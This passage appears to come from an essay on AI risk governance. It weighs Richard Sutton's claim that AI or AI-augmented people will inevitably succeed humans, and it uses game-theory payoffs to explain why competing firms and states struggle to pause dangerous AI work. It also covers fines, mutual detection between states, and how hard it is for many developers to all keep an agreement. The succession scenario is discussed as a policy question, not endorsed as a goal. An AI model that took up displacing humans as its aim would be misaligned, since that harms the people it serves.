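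Sutton's argument doesn't depend on calling the process evolution. Its conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because he predicts succession either to AI or to AI-augmented people, who could still have human bodies and children. His last step has some support from what people did to large mammals. Within human societies, though, the cleverest people don't automatically gain the most power, because laws and property also affect who gets resources.

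Sutton also wants the first step of his argument to remain true. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he prefers "decentralized cooperation" between people or machines with different goals. If governments took his advice, they would preserve one of the conditions that he thinks make succession inevitable.

Competition is still a serious obstacle, as Hendrycks argues. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to pause a dangerous project. Each gains 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue. If only one continues, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each firm does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and gain 1 instead of 3.

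Now suppose a government imposes a fine of 2 on any firm that continues. If its rival pauses, a firm gets 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing. If its rival continues, the firm gets 0 by pausing and loses 1 by continuing. Both firms therefore pause, although their motives have not changed.

States are harder to restrain because no higher government can fine them. They have to detect one another's violations and punish them, perhaps by restricting trade. Rival states cooperated to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, but nobody stood to gain much from letting it spread. Powerful AI, by contrast, could bring money and military advantage. Huxley thought that any of his colonists who "waste their energies in contests with one another" would have little chance against the wilderness.

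The number of developers matters too. If 20 of them sign an agreement and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is only 36 per cent. The harm from one violation depends on what a single developer can build. Inspectors would have only a few sites to watch if the most dangerous systems require enormous data centres, but millions if ordinary computers are enough.
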